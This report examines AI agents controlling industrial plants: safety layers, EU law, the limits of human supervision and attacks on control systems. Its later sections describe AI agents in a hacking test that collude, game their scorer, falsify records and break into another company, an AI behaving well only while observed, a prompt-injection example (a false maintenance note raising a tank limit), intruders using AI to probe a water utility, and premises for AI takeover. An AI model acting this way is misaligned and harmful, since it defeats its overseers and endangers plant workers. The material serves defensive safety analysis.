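One solution is to check the state of the whole process instead of each command. Safe-SDL's digital twin can start from the tank's current state, so it could detect that heating is unsafe because the stirrer is off. But the twin has to simulate the hot spot. If its designers assumed that the resin is always well mixed, it will approve heating with the stirrer off.

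Another approach is to keep monitoring after each command. In the design by Zhang and colleagues, a separate program compares temperature, force and distance with their limits throughout the experiment, including long waits when the AI does nothing. It stops the work if a reading gets too close to its limit or is out of date. This can catch a slow reaction that began with several harmless steps, but only if a sensor measures the danger. The researchers acknowledge that unknown chemical reactions need other protection.

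Physical limits can be more dependable because they work for any sequence of commands. Suppose the factory fits a narrow section in the steam pipe that lets through at most 28 kilowatts of heat. With the tank's true heat loss of 0.48 kilowatts per degree and a room at 20 °C, the highest temperature that steam can maintain is:

20 + 28 / 0.48 = 78.3 °C

No series of steam commands can heat the well-mixed tank above the calculated maximum temperature, so the engineers don't have to predict what the AI will do. The calculation fails if the resin produces its own heat, so the engineers might also limit how much reactive material the tank can hold. Restrictions like these make a facility slower and less flexible, which is a drawback in a laboratory where researchers want to try unfamiliar experiments.

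Physical limits and independent shutdown systems should cover the hazards that could kill someone, while software checks catch more frequent, less serious mistakes. It is harder to defend against an AI or a person who deliberately looks for harmful combinations.

### European law on machinery and AI

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Its strictest rules on AI concern safety functions that learn. If a safety component uses machine learning and has "self-evolving" behaviour, an independent body has to assess it before it goes on sale, whether it is sold separately or built into a machine. It is unclear from the wording whether this covers a network that stopped learning before the manufacturer sold it.

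The regulation also requires manufacturers to consider hazards that could emerge as a machine's behaviour evolves as intended, according to a passage quoted by the compliance company IBF Solutions. An owner who connects an AI agent to an existing machine may take on the manufacturer's duties if the change creates new risks that require extra protection.

The EU AI Act would have added its own requirements for high-risk AI in machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this in July. The European Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, so that manufacturers can follow one set of rules. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes this as moving the protection rather than dropping it, although much depends on what the Commission writes.

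| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including its own rules on safety functions that learn |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act rules for high-risk uses on a separate list, such as safety components in water, gas and electricity supply |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act rules for high-risk AI in other regulated products, and the latest date for the new AI requirements for machinery |

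EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives three examples of AI that affects a machine's safety: an anti-collision device, a vision system that detects people, and a control system for a safety component. An AI that only improves speed, energy use or product quality doesn't normally count as a safety component, but it does if its failure would endanger health and safety.

At the paint factory, whether the AI's failure would endanger people could depend on the other layers of protection. It clearly would if the AI were the only thing keeping the resin below a dangerous temperature. If an independent shutdown system could handle any wrong set point, the owner would have a good argument that the AI's failure would not endanger anyone. That interpretation is untested, but it would give owners a reason to install protection that doesn't depend on the AI.

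Even a safety component counts as high-risk under these rules only if the machine belongs to a listed category for which the law provides independent assessment. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy reports the UK government's view that relatively few machines currently meet both conditions (*Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact*, 2026). Many AI agents that choose schedules and set points will probably fall outside the strictest rules, although general safety law still applies to the plant. Separate law covers large stores of dangerous chemicals, and owners also face pressure from liability and insurance.

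### Robot standards and Chinese testing

ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, was last revised in 2025. It covers the robot and the workplace around it, including limits on force and pressure when robots share space with people. The safety functions can be separate from the program that chooses the robot's movements, so an AI could plan the movements while certified equipment enforces the speed limit and controls the emergency stop.

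For example, a scanner can stop a robot when a person gets too close. Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the robot moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot takes another 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to brake. The minimum distance is:

1.6 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.1 metres

Engineers would add a margin for measurement errors and for a person reaching out an arm. The calculation doesn't depend on why the robot was moving, so it holds whether an AI or a fixed program controls the robot. But if the AI can pick up a longer tool or a heavier load, the engineers have to allow for the longest reach and the slowest stop.

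Humanoid robots complicate this approach, because cutting the power to a robot that balances on two legs can make it fall on someone. A wheeled robot like the one at Erlangen avoids much of this problem. ISO has begun work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that need active control to stay upright.

These standards cover the robot's movements more than the quality of an agent's decisions. In China, organisations are starting to discuss how to test the agents. CGTN's *As AI makes decisions for factories, who keeps it in check?* (2026) reports that a conference in Beijing from 1 to 3 December included a forum on whether industrial agents can work together and how to test their reliability. The Internet Society of China and the World Data Organization hosted it. Useful tests would have to measure how often an agent causes a dangerous upset, because engineers need that number to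 decide how much protection the other safety layers must provide.

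## What human supervisors can and cannot do

Besides acting as a safety layer, operators catch mistakes that would ruin a batch without endangering anyone. In both cases the supervisor has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act in time:

time to notice + understand + decide + act < time until damage

Suppose the steam valve on the paint factory's tank sticks open, and the resin warms by half a degree per minute. An alarm sounds at 77 °C and the resin spoils at 85 °C, so the operator has 16 minutes to stop the heating. She is busy with another tank and takes 3 minutes to look at the alarm. She needs 6 minutes to check a second thermometer and work out that the valve is stuck, 4 to get permission to interrupt the batch, and 4 to walk to the hand valve. Each step is reasonably quick, but the total is 17 minutes. The automatic shutdown prevents an accident, but the batch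 is ruined.

### The work that automation leaves

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary set of remaining tasks. On most days the operator just watches the system, but has to take over when something goes wrong in a way the designers didn't foresee.

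An operator who has spent years watching an automatic system may perform like a beginner when taking over, because manual control skills fade without use. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing above and below the target. Taking over also requires more skill than routine control, because something has probably already gone wrong with the process.

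The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled processes by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who takes over suddenly has no time to do this. Automatic control can also hide the fault. If the tank's insulation slowly deteriorates, the PLC opens the steam valve a little further each day and the temperature stays at 70 °C. The operator sees a normal temperature until the valve is fully open and the PLC can no longer compensate.

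Bainbridge's most serious objection is that if a computer is installed because it makes better decisions than people, a person can't check those decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. She called this monitoring "an impossible task". The objection applies even more to an AI agent, whose decisions may not follow any rule the operator could look up.

She also warned that the first supervisors of automated plants were former manual operators, relying on skills that their successors would never acquire. The best recent evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of doctors who search the bowel for precancerous growths. After AI assistance became routine, the share of unassisted examinations in which they found at least one growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out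 other causes, and a later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, describes the evidence on the question as scarce. It would still be unwise to assume that plant operators won't lose skills in the same way.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research that followed Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, in which people watched a clock-like dial for occasional double steps of its pointer. Mackworth's subjects missed more double steps after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or eliminated the extra misses, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

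Psychologists disagree about the cause. People may become worse at telling a signal from background noise, which researchers measure as sensitivity:

d′ = (average strength of signals − average strength of noise) / spread of the noise

Human supervisors may miss a signal because it is hard to see, because they have become more reluctant to report doubtful signals, or because they have stopped looking. An owner would need to make the display clearer in the first case, make false alarms less embarrassing in the second, and give supervisors more breaks in the third.

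*Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* describes a recent experiment with 900 trials in 18 minutes. Sensitivity fell by 1.09 standard deviations among people who got no feedback and by 0.40 among those who got it regularly. A control room can't easily give operators regular feedback, because real faults are too rare. Tasks in such experiments are also more monotonous than most operators' work, so the exact figures don't apply to them.

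Bainbridge concluded that automatic alarms have to do the monitoring. But somebody then has to notice when an alarm fails. She doubted that making operators keep a log would help, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

### Over-trust in work that looks right

An AI agent's mistakes may not trigger an alarm. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to supervise an agent that wrote short Python programs. The program was correct in a third of the tasks, visibly failed a test in another third, and passed the test but contained a defect in the rest. The participants knew that the test covered only basic functions.

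The supervisors caught 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5. A visible failure seemed to make them more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of the 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

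Skill in the underlying work helped people catch defects. Advanced programmers caught 57 percent of the silent defects and beginners 17 percent, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The overall detection rate rose from 28 to 51 percent after participants had seen how their first three programs performed, although they had also had more practice by then. Gaze and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish people who caught a defect from those who missed one, so an owner probably couldn't use these measures to tell whether a supervisor was really checking.

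Experts make the same mistake when they review advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* also reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

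Training in AI use doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9 percent, while those given deliberately wrong advice on three of the cases scored 73.3 percent.

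Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a partial remedy on 72 doctors. One group saw the AI's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without these cues. A plant could give its operators a similar warning light, but it would wrongly show green when all the models made the same mistake.

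These reviewers had one case to judge and were clearly told to judge it. A control-room operator may have to follow dozens of processes, but may also have alarms and instruments that a radiologist lacks.

### 275 alarms at Milford Haven

More alarms don't necessarily solve the problem. On 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery near Milford Haven in Wales. Operators spent about five hours trying to keep the plant under control. The control system showed one vessel's outlet valve as open when it was shut. Liquid kept entering the vessel but couldn't leave, so the pressure rose and the vessel vented into the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas. Liquid eventually overfilled a drum in that system and broke a corroded pipe. About 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, and 26 people suffered minor injuries.

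In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even if they had split the alarms evenly, each would have had less than five seconds to read an alarm, work out what it meant and respond.

*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a report by Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, describes failures at every stage of supervision. There were too many alarms, and the control-room graphics gave no overview of the process. Even without the alarms, operators would have struggled to understand what was happening because the valve signal was false. They also kept the unit running when they should have shut it down. Management had contributed earlier by maintaining the plant poorly and modifying it without properly assessing the change.

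An AI could have read 275 alarms in seconds and might have noticed that liquid was entering the vessel but not leaving. But if it had relied on the valve signal, it could have reached the same wrong conclusion as the operators and explained it fluently.

### One person and twenty machines

Owners usually want one person to supervise many machines. Suppose a factory has 20, and each needs help every four hours for six minutes. The share of the supervisor's time that this takes is:

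20 × 6 / 240 = 0.5

The supervisor is busy half the time. If calls come at random, about half of them arrive during another call, and a machine waits about three minutes on average. With 40 machines, the calls would fill the whole shift and the supervisor could never catch up.

The calculation includes only problems that a machine reports. The supervisor also needs time to look for unreported problems, so the idle half may not be spare.

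It also assumes that the machines fail independently. If all 20 use the same AI model, a faulty update or a lost network connection could stop them together. The supervisor would then have 120 minutes of work at once. The first machine would get help immediately, the last would wait 114 minutes, and the average wait would be 57 minutes. Including repair time, the factory would lose 21 machine-hours, compared with 3 if the same 20 stops were spread out at random. If each machine were a tank whose resin spoiled after 16 minutes, the supervisor would save two of the 20.

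A single fix, such as restoring the previous version of the model, may work for a fault that several machines share, but the factory has to prepare it beforehand. The factory can also update two machines first and wait before updating the rest. Neither measure helps if the shared model makes the same unnoticed mistake on every machine, because nobody is called to fix it.

### Approving actions, setting limits and watching

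A supervisor can approve every action, approve limits in advance, or watch the AI and stop it when necessary. The right choice depends mainly on how quickly a mistake causes damage and whether the damage is reversible.

| Time before damage | Mistakes are easy to undo | Mistakes are hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Watching with power to stop, as when an AI reorders the cleaning schedule | Approval of each action, as when an AI adds an expensive ingredient |
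| Minutes | Limits set in advance, with a person watching, as when an AI changes the tank's set point | Tight limits, approval before the riskiest steps, and automatic protection |
| Seconds or less | Limits that equipment enforces, with a person reviewing the results later | Automatic protection that needs no person, or a different process |

Approval is in theory the strictest form of supervision, but it takes a lot of time. If the tank's AI makes 300 decisions a day and the operator needs two minutes to check each one, checking takes ten hours. At ten seconds each, the operator could approve them all in 50 minutes, but would hardly be checking them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that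 such reflexive review can continue for a long time before a failure reveals it. If only 15 of the 300 decisions were irreversible, the operator could check those properly in half an hour.

Slow planning decisions suit approval better, which is one reason why a person can reasonably keep the final decision on Erlangen's production plan.

Setting limits in advance lets supervisors make decisions when nobody is in a hurry. The Toronto chemistry agent could work for more than eight hours without a message because a researcher had already approved its limits. MIT Technology Review Insights' *Pairing industrial AI autonomy and human control* (2026), which the industrial software company AVEVA sponsored, predicts that operators will spend less time approving routine actions and more time defining such limits. However, whoever sets the limits has to anticipate future conditions, including harmful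 combinations of permitted actions.

A supervisor can prevent damage only by completing all four steps before it happens. Bainbridge thought manual shutdown was usable when a process could wait several minutes while the operator worked out what was happening. For failures that occur within a few seconds, she considered a reliable automatic response necessary, whatever it cost. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the process.

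### When a stop button is dangerous

Stopping a plant run by an AI can mean disconnecting the AI or stopping the equipment. Disconnecting the AI leaves the ordinary controllers working, usually with the last set points they received. This is harmless if those set points were good, but if the AI has just set the tank to an unsafe 90 °C, the PLC will keep heating it. Stopping the equipment ends the heating but may also stop something that was keeping the process safe.

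Suppose the paint factory makes another resin whose reaction gives off 100 kilowatts of heat, and a pump circulates cooling water to remove it. Warming the batch by one degree takes 8,000 kilojoules. If a stop button cuts power to everything, including the pump, the resin warms at:

100 / 8,000 = 0.0125 °C per second, or 0.75 °C per minute

At that rate the resin would go from 70 to 85 °C in 20 minutes, but it would actually take less time because the reaction speeds up as the resin warms. A safe stop for this tank closes the steam and ingredient valves but keeps the stirrer and cooling pump running, on backup power if necessary.

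Sometimes the operator can't stop the danger and has to hold the process steady until someone repairs the equipment. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated formaldehyde plant where the cooling water system fails and only a worker out in the plant can fix it. For 18 minutes, during a flood of alarms, the control-room operator has to keep the reactor from overheating or shutting down. An agent that switched itself off at the first sign of trouble would leave the operator with the hardest part of that job.

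Engineers can automate a plant's move to a stable waiting condition, known as "safe park". In an experiment reported by Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, operators with safe-park automation felt less overloaded and released less material to the flare. Better alarm design also reduced their sense of overload, but they released about as much material as before. This suggests that the supervisor of an AI-run plant should have a tested button that takes the process to a safe condition, as well as clearer alarms. The button should also block further commands from the AI until a person hands control back.

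### Whether a nominal supervisor helps

Many manufacturers want people to stay in charge. In *Factory 2030 runs on more than code*, Norbert Jung (2025), who heads the factory software developer Bosch Connected Industry, argues for keeping a human on the loop "by design". He says the most successful agents present options, show their reasoning and, when their confidence is low, defer to people. Operators then stay in control and have better information, and the company can trace why an agent recommended something.

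Deferring to a human is sensible for problems the AI recognises. It does less for confident mistakes, since an agent that is sure of a wrong answer won't defer. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions. One of Jung's own examples is a scheduling agent that can reshuffle shifts, reassign workers and notify them in real time. This leaves the supervisor little opportunity to object beforehand.

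The opposing view is that a supervisor who can't supervise effectively adds delay and takes the blame. Bainbridge cites a study in which a system performed worse with computer assistance, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer was extra work. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is held responsible for a system they had little control over. An operator who clicked "approve" 300 times a day could easily end up in that position.

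According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers of high-risk systems are expected under the EU AI Act to watch for anomalies, avoid relying on the systems too much, interpret their outputs and override them when necessary. The researchers argue that such frameworks barely address whether a person can realistically do this at every decision.

A weak supervisor still catches some mistakes. Dissanayake's participants prevented 28 defects. The danger is that the owner expects a supervisor to catch more than they do. If engineers assume that an operator misses one dangerous fault in ten, but the operator misses 61 percent, as the participants did with silent defects, accidents will be about six times as frequent as planned. The real factor may be much smaller, because programming differs from plant operation and people respond better to an alarm than to a hidden defect. But if the owner hasn't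 measured it, having a person watching isn't a good reason to remove other protection.

### Time, information, practice and authority

A supervisor has enough time if the four steps fit within the time the process allows, even on a night when several machines need attention. Often the cheapest way to gain time is to change the process, for example by heating the resin more slowly. Breaks and rotation between jobs also help. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation and pauses built into the software where a person needs to think.

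Some of the supervisor's information has to come from outside the AI. An operator who sees only the agent's summary can't tell that the agent has misread a probe. Bainbridge suggested wiring the main displays directly to the process and using computer-generated screens for detail. The tank's operator would need the second thermometer, the steam flow and a simple overview of what enters and leaves the tank, and should be able to go and look at it.

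To keep operators in practice, Bainbridge proposed letting them control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or else training them on a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce unknown faults, so she recommended teaching general strategies for finding and containing a problem. She advised against making the real system fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. Refresher training isn't enough for new staff, who haven't yet learned the skills. The manufacturing consultant Michael Holmes (2026), in *AI manufacturing must start with workers*, calls for supervised practice and for experienced colleagues to explain the exceptions that manuals leave out.

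Giving people authority partly means naming who decides. Automation World's *Quick Take* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an AI predicts that a critical machine will fail. Maintenance wants to stop it, production has orders to fill, spare parts are three days away, and finance wants the cheapest option. If nobody has settled in advance who makes the decision, the machine may fail while they discuss it. The operator on duty should be able to stop or safe-park the process without asking permission, and shouldn't be punished if the alarm is false. In the example of the stuck steam valve, getting permission took 4 of the 17 minutes. Without that step, the operator would have saved the batch with 3 minutes to spare.

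An owner can test the operators with drills on a simulator, timing them from the first sign of a fault until the process is safe. Thirty successes in a row would show with 95 percent confidence that they fail less than about one time in ten, the rate designers often assume. The drills should include faults that trigger no alarm, and some should come unannounced near the end of a night shift.

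## When the AI, or someone using it, is the threat

Engineers design alarms, shutdown systems and operator drills mainly for accidental faults, such as a steam valve sticking. An intruder, or an AI whose aims conflict with its owner's, could wait until the end of a night shift and silence the alarm before causing the same fault.

### When failures are no longer independent

Suppose the AI that runs the paint factory's tank sends a dangerous set point by mistake once a year. The shutdown system and the relief valve each fail once in every 100 times they have to act. If these failures are independent, the tank bursts at a rate of:

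1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year, or once in 10,000 years

Now suppose that an intruder who wants to burst the tank gets into the plant's network once in 20 years. The shutdown controller is on the same network, and half of these intruders manage to disable it before they raise the set point. Only the relief valve is left:

0.05 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.00025 per year, or once in 4,000 years

The attack is 20 times rarer than the mistake but bursts the tank more often. If the intruder also adds ingredients that react faster than the valve can vent, the valve no longer helps, and the tank bursts once in 40 years, even though the equipment is as reliable as before.

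Nobody has reliable figures for how often such attacks happen, and the rate can jump when someone publishes a new software flaw. The calculation is therefore more useful for finding which layers one attacker could defeat together than for predicting accidents.

An attacker can also search for weaknesses. If only one of the 3.2 million possible sequences of five actions is dangerous, an AI that makes random mistakes will probably never perform it. Someone with a copy of the plant's digital twin could test 100 sequences a second and try them all in about nine hours.

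A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety in these cases, because the 3/T rule assumes that a system behaves the same way during a trial and afterwards. An AI that could tell it was in a trial might behave well until the trial ended, and an intruder may spend months in a network before interfering with anything.

### Protections that still hold

| Protection | Against a deliberate attack |
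|---|---|
| Mechanical limits, such as a narrow steam pipe | Hold, because no command can change them, but only for the hazard that engineers sized them for |
| Shutdown hardware with its own probe and no network connection | Holds unless someone tampers with it in person |
| Shutdown hardware that accepts new programs over the network | Weakens, because one intruder may reach it and the ordinary controller |
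| Physical custody of materials | Holds as long as nobody deceives or bribes the people with the keys |
| Software checks on commands | Weaken, because an attacker can look for gaps or change the limits |
| Testing in a digital twin | Weakens, because an attacker can exploit whatever the twin leaves out |
| Reports that the AI writes about its own work | Weaken most, because the suspect is also the witness |

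Custody means that a person or a locked store controls a material, so no command can release it. Suppose a hardener gives off 2,000 kilojoules per kilogram when it reacts, and a batch of resin needs 8,000 kilojoules to warm by one degree. If the pump can draw on a 200-kilogram drum of hardener, an attacker could heat the resin by 50 degrees. If a worker loads only the 20 kilograms needed for the next batch, the limit is 5 degrees, whatever commands the pump receives. But someone has to load every batch, so the tank can't run unattended for long.

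Shutdown hardware needs similar physical protection. In 2017, intruders used the Triton malware to reach the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers had a key switch to block reprogramming, but someone had left it set to allow changes.

If an operator suspects the AI, reading its log can't settle the matter. Readings from a steam meter connected to a recorder that the AI can't write to would be much better evidence.

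### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI went beyond the limits of a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of a model for the analysis.

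Each agent's task in the test was to break into a piece of software by a particular route. Some agents were accidentally given tasks with no solution and began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 ended up sharing an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

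METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test scored them. They believed a second check would reject answers obtained by cheating, but OpenAI's version of the test had none. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, largely because they thought it would help the group. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others.

About 7 percent of the transcripts that METR examined contained false records of what the agent had done. All the cases it found involved small experiments, although it might have missed more skillful falsification. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, adds that the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

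OpenAI's staff noticed a problem quickly but took weeks to understand it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), security staff then rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase an earlier message board that the people in charge didn't know existed. The tests resumed, and the agents soon built another board. OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July, 22 days after the June alert.

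### What the incident shows about plants

None of these agents controlled a plant, so the incident isn't evidence that AI agents would damage one. The models were also running with reduced safeguards, in a hacking test. METR didn't investigate whether the models would have done worse harm in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. It relied on AI agents to read most of the material, and found that those agents made errors.

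The incident is better evidence about whether separate agents stay independent of one another. A factory might use different agents for scheduling, inspection and maintenance, and count each as a check on the others. At OpenAI, agents with different tasks began to work together once they had a message board, and a factory's shared maintenance log would give them a similar place to write. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent quickly joined it. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took no part, but many of those may never have found the board.

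OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. Factory managers also sometimes set targets that an agent can't meet. If one tells an agent to deliver 500 drives by Friday and an interlock keeps stopping the line, a persistent agent might start to treat the interlock as an obstacle. The owner can reduce this risk by rewarding the agent for reporting that it can't meet the target.

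OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and concluded that capable agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". The limits a plant's owner places on an agent should therefore be ones it couldn't remove even with the skills of a good hacker.

### Intrusion into operational technology

An AI with good aims can still give an intruder a way into the plant. In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC warn against letting language models make safety decisions because the models are unreliable and can invent information. Those problems would matter even if nobody attacked a plant. The agencies also warn that attackers can manipulate AI to get around safety measures. One method is prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that the AI reads. For example, an agent might read a false maintenance note stating that tank 3 has a new upper limit of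 95 °C, and act on it.

The guidance is voluntary. Its main recommendations for AI that influences a physical process are:

- Limit the AI's active control unless a human is in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.
- Keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control.
- Send data out to the AI instead of giving the AI a permanent connection into the plant's network.
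- Record the AI's actions under an identity of its own, so that investigators can tell them from a person's.

An owner who followed this strictly would keep most agents on the two lowest rungs of the ladder of delegation. An agent that moves the tank's set point between 65 and 75 °C without approval needs a route into the plant, and an intruder could use the same route. As a compromise, the owner could let only the set point through and have the PLC reject any value outside that range. An intruder who took over the agent could then spoil some paint but couldn't overheat the tank without also reprogramming the PLC.

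Attackers have begun to use AI to find such routes. The security company Dragos investigated an intrusion in January 2026 at a water utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico. Its report, *AI in the Breach*, describes how an unknown intruder used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to explore the utility's office network. Claude identified a gateway to the control systems as a valuable target, although the intruder had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment. The attempt to get through the gateway failed.

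Dragos concludes that AI reduced the time and expertise the intruder needed but added no new way of attacking industrial equipment. It also says it has not yet seen AI autonomously disrupt a plant. These findings are fairly credible because Dragos sells industrial security and has little commercial reason to play down the threat. However, they apply to early 2026, and models have improved a great deal since.

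A simpler attack did more harm that summer. Between 26 and 28 July, pumps and other equipment failed at water systems across the United States. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that the attackers targeted more than 30 systems in Minnesota alone, and that the FBI confirmed similar attacks in at least seven states. The attackers appeared to choose devices open to the internet, including some still using their original passwords. The published accounts don't mention any use of AI.

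In Braham, a Minnesota town of about 1,700 people, workers took manual control of a pump and restored the flow within a couple of hours. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* reports that the town's water tower usually holds enough water for two days. In Plymouth, officials disconnected compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewer lift stations and ran them manually. Both towns had people who could operate the equipment by hand. A plant with no such workers would have needed its stored water to last until someone arrived.

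Attacks on many sites at once also undermine plans that rely on a few experts to look after a large fleet. *French Supermarket Cyberattack Exposes Potential Risks for U.S. Grocers* (Bosch, 2026) describes an attack that disrupted refrigeration at about 700 shops. If each shop needed a two-hour visit, ten technicians would each have 140 hours of work, and the food would spoil long before they finished.

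In August, NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), written with four other US agencies, reported that attackers were using AI-written programs against Siemens controllers, including types that run safety functions. The agencies thought the attackers were still gathering information and preparing, but warned that intruders could manipulate interlocks and emergency shutdown systems.

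In December, Industrial Cyber Brief's *CyberAv3ngers now target safety controls on exposed controllers* (2026) summarised research by the security group Unit 42 on hackers linked to Iran. The hackers used to deface operators' screens and now manipulate safety controls at water and energy sites. An owner therefore can't assume that a shutdown controller will still work when the ordinary controller is under attack.

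Intrusions are not rare. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the SANS Institute recorded its largest one-year jump in such incidents, although an incident need not have affected any machine. Many of the remedies are basic, such as changing default passwords and taking controllers off the open internet. One Minnesota wastewater operator told McLaughlin that he had kept internet-connected technology out of his system because securing it would take too much time, money and expertise. An owner who connects an AI agent to a plant takes on that security work and expense.

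### Dangerous orders to a remote laboratory

Some laboratories let customers design experiments online, which robots then carry out. A customer with harmful aims wouldn't need to break in, because the laboratory would do the work as a normal order.

Checks that protect the equipment don't solve this problem. The Google laboratory software described by Delley and colleagues simulates every block of commands before the robot moves. In one test it stopped an agent from lowering eight pipette tips, together 72.0 millimetres across, into a trough 71.2 millimetres long. It also applies rules on chemical compatibility. But a harmful experiment that is mechanically sound and uses compatible chemicals would pass, because these checks don't assess what the customer wants the product for.

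A laboratory therefore has to screen the customer and the order as well. Many companies that make DNA to order already check who the customer is and compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins. An experiment is harder to screen than a sequence because steps such as growing cells or purifying a protein have many innocent uses. A customer could also divide the work among several suppliers so that none of them sees the whole project. Suppliers could counter this by sharing records of suspicious orders, but they would have to protect honest customers' secrets.

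Screening also produces many false alarms. Suppose a laboratory gets 10,000 orders a year, of which one is dangerous. Its screen flags 95 percent of dangerous orders and 2 percent of harmless ones:

harmless orders flagged = 9,999 × 0.02 ≈ 200

The reviewer would see about 200 harmless orders for each dangerous one. At an hour each, the reviews would take five weeks of one person's time a year, which is manageable. Staying alert would be harder, as it is whenever people watch for something that almost never appears. The laboratory could mix in realistic test orders to measure how many the reviewer catches.

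AI could help screen orders by working out what all the steps in an order would produce together. It should judge the materials and steps rather than the customer's description, because a dishonest customer would write a reassuring one and might include instructions aimed at the AI. The agent that runs the experiments shouldn't also approve the orders, because a customer who misled it once would then face no second check.

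Keeping materials in human custody helps here too. In the protein trial at Ginkgo, GPT-5 could use only what the laboratory stocked, and staff bought any new ingredients. A remote laboratory could require a person to release listed materials and approve every shipment. Many customers need only the measurements, so the laboratory could send them the data and destroy the samples, which would leave a dangerous customer with much less to misuse.

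### Whether AI could stop depending on people

AI systems now depend on people for electricity, cooling, spare parts and new chips. An AI that turned against people would risk losing all of these, which gives people some protection even if its aims are bad. Some researchers worry that AI control of production could eventually remove this protection. The argument has four premises:

- AI becomes able to direct physical work at least as well as people do.
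- Machines become able to do that work without people, including repairs and the making of more machines.
- An AI whose aims conflict with people's gains control of enough of these machines.
- People can't take back control in time, for example by cutting off power or materials.

If all four held, the AI could maintain and expand its own hardware, and harming people would no longer threaten its survival.

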